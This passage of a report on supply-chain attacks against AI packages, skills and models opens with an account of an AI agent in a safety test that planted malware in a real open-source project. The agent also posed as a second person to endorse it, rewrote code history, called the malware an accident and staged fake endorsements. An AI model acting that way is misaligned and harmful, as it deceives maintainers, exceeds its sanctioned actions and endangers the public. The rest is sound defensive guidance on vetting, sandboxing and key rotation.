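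In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its goal by submitting a change with hidden malware to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, created a second account to pose as another person endorsing the change. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote its code history, called the malware an accident and timed further endorsements to look independent, according to The Record. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

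The attempt failed because a maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code also opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The test doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. AISI's October follow-up (2026) treats the model's failure to respect its limits as one of the causes.

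An agent can easily produce accounts, comments and emails, so vetting should give no weight to an endorsement from an account that nobody can identify. Even a real identity is weak evidence. Koi describes the developer of `postmark-mcp` as an engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

Reputation can help a team decide which of two packages to examine first, but it shouldn't replace the examination. It is more useful to check whether someone other than the author must approve each change, since that requirement stopped Mythos 5. An attacker can still get around it, as the one who hijacked LiteLLM in October did by approving the malicious release with a second stolen identity.

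### Limiting access and replacing keys

Limits on access can still reduce the harm when every earlier check has missed a problem. They are hardest to set for skills. Li and colleagues point out that a skill doesn't have to declare what access it needs, so nobody can tell from the skill whether a sandbox is tight enough. The team has to write its own list of the folders, keys and network addresses that the task requires, and block everything else. If the skill then fails, the team can add missing items one at a time and ask why the skill needs each one.

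Li and colleagues also describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran working ransomware through a skill that the user had approved only once.

The operating system or a container should enforce the limits, because an agent's own defences are weak. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

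Each part should have its own keys, with a spending limit where the provider offers one. This restricts what a thief can do and makes the keys easier to replace, because the team knows which ones a hostile part could reach.

After an incident, the team should revoke those keys at once, rebuild the machine, and then put new keys on it. The LiteLLM malware could keep running after users removed the package, so it could have stolen any new keys added before the rebuild. The step is complete when somebody has tried each old key and seen it fail, a test that would have revealed LiteLLM's forgotten master key.

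Replacing keys on a fixed schedule helps less. In the thefts that Wiz followed, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes, so even monthly replacement would usually come too late. Tokens that expire within minutes, such as those from Trusted Publishing, are better where a service supports them.

### Eight cases against six checks

In the next table, "stopped" means the check would have stopped the attack for a user who applied it. "Limited" means the check would have reduced the harm or stopped only part of the campaign.

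| Case | Official source | Older version pinned | Seven-day cooldown | Signature or attestation | Files read or compared | Access limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | No effect | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | Limited |
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | No effect | Stopped | No effect |
| ClawHavoc skills, early 2026 | Limited | No effect | Limited | No effect | Stopped | No effect |
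| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No effect | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | Stopped | Limited |
| Paperclip copies, July 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | No effect | Stopped | Limited |
| Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Stopped | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped | Limited |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No effect | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | Stopped | Limited |
| `Mir2k` models, November 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | Stopped | No effect |

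Several of these cells are open to dispute.

Checking for an official source would have caught the ClawHavoc skills that imitated a real product, but a generic wallet tracker has no official version to compare it with. The check works for the `Mir2k` models only if the user is willing to go without an "uncensored" model.

Pinning helps people who already use a component. A new user has no older version to keep, and has to choose one from before the attack. For the Paperclip copies, that means a copy saved between 5 and 11 July. Pinning does not protect against the ClawHavoc skills or the fake Qwen2 models, which were malicious from the start.

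The cooldown for `postmark-mcp` would have cut the exposure from eight days to about one. ClawHub removed many, but not all, of the ClawHavoc skills within a week. A cooldown in pip doesn't cover models, skills or the Docker images in the October LiteLLM attack, so users of those would have to impose the delay themselves.

Signatures look almost useless in these cases, but the cases somewhat understate their value because attacks that signatures prevent rarely become public. An attestation check would have caught only the second round of the Ultralytics attack. LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing in March, so a missing attestation would not have raised suspicion. A user who insisted on the original developer's signature would have rejected the fake Qwen2 models, but would also have to reject every genuine unsigned model.

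Reading the files performs best, but this column benefits most from hindsight because it assumes that somebody reads every relevant file and recognises the hostile line. That is realistic for a skill or a chat template, but not for every package an application installs.

Limited access would not have helped with `postmark-mcp`, because the package stole only the emails it was supposed to send. A list of permitted recipients would have blocked the stolen copies, but few teams could work with one. In the ClawHavoc and `Mir2k` cases, the user pasted the command into a terminal, outside any sandbox around the agent or model. Limited access would have protected keys from the fake Qwen2 models, but the miner could still have used the graphics card.

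Marketplace scans have no column because their results change over time.

### How long attacks lasted and who found them

| Case | Type | Time available | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October | Hijack | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Researchers at Upwind |
| LiteLLM, March | Hijack | 2 hours 32 minutes | An engineer's laptop froze |
| Telnyx | Hijack | 3 hours 42 minutes | Researchers' reports to PyPI |
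| `Mir2k` models | Impostor | Less than a week | A search of all GGUF models |
| `postmark-mcp` | Impostor | Up to eight days | Koi's monitoring of new versions |
| ClawHavoc skills | Impostor | Days, and longer for later ones | Koi's audit of the whole site |
| Paperclip copies | Impostor | 22 days after turning malicious | Zenity's investigation |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Impostor | Up to several weeks | Backup files the attacker left behind |

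The hijacks lasted hours, while the impostors lasted days or weeks. A hijacked package reaches thousands of machines at once, and security companies watch popular packages closely. An impostor may have few users, and they have no earlier version to compare it with. PyPI says that most of the malware it receives comes as new packages, and that people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day.

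The marketplace may also explain part of the difference, since all three hijacks were on PyPI, which is watched more closely than the skill and model sites. A cooldown is therefore most useful for popular packages, while for skills and models the team should put more effort into checking the source.

The published rates of malicious skills and models are a poor guide to which marketplace is safer. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 11.9%. Malspark found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.002%. Taken literally, these rates would make a skill about 5,400 times as likely to be malicious as a model.

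One campaign accounts for most of this gap. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls to six in 2,522, or 0.24%, which is still about 100 times Malspark's rate. The searches also differed. Koi looked for any malicious behaviour during a wave of uploads, before ClawHub had removed most of them. Malspark searched for only two techniques, among models Hugging Face had not already taken down.

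The totals aren't comparable either. Volunteers publish many GGUF versions of the same few models, which adds harmless repositories and lowers the rate for models, while the ClawHavoc attackers published many copies of the same skill, which raised the rate for skills. A fair comparison, which nobody seems to have published, would need random samples from both sites on the same day, with people checking every file for the same kinds of harm.

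### What the checks cost a small team

Suppose a team of four wants an assistant that answers questions about supplier contracts. The team plans to use LiteLLM as the gateway to several model providers, a small open model in GGUF format for confidential documents, and a PDF skill from ClawHub. The times below are rough estimates, in minutes of work, for an engineer who has done these checks before.

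| Check | Package | Model | Skill | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the source | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Pin or save a version | 15 | 10 | 5 | Up to seven days for new releases |
| Examine the files | 30 | 20 | 30 | None |
| Test for hidden behaviour | – | 120 | – | Half a day of computing |
| Limit access | 90 | 20 | 30 | None |
| Total | 140 | 175 | 70 | |

The whole procedure takes about six and a half hours. The cooldown doesn't delay the first install, because the team can choose a release that is already a week old, provided it has no known vulnerability. After that, updates might take half an hour a month, mostly to compare the new skill and package versions with the old ones. The team should install security fixes without waiting for the cooldown, but should still compare them with the old versions first.

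A team that can't spare a day should first drop the search for hidden behaviour in the model. That check takes the most time, and there is no publicly confirmed case of such a backdoor harming real users. The team still has to test whether the model answers questions about contracts correctly. It should keep the full search if the model will write code or act without supervision.

The next check to drop is the comparison of the package's files with its source code. In all three package hijacks in the table of checks, a lock file or a cooldown would have given the same protection. An automatic search for new start-up files is still worth keeping, since it takes seconds. Dropping this comparison and the previous check cuts the work to just under four hours.

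Confirming the sources, pinning versions at least a week old and reading the skill take 75 minutes in total, and together would have stopped all eight attacks in the table. Limiting access is still worth another 140 minutes, because the table includes only attacks that somebody noticed and the checks could miss others. If the team is short of time, it could start by giving LiteLLM its own keys with a low spending limit, which takes perhaps 15 minutes, and add the firewall rules before it loads any confidential contracts.
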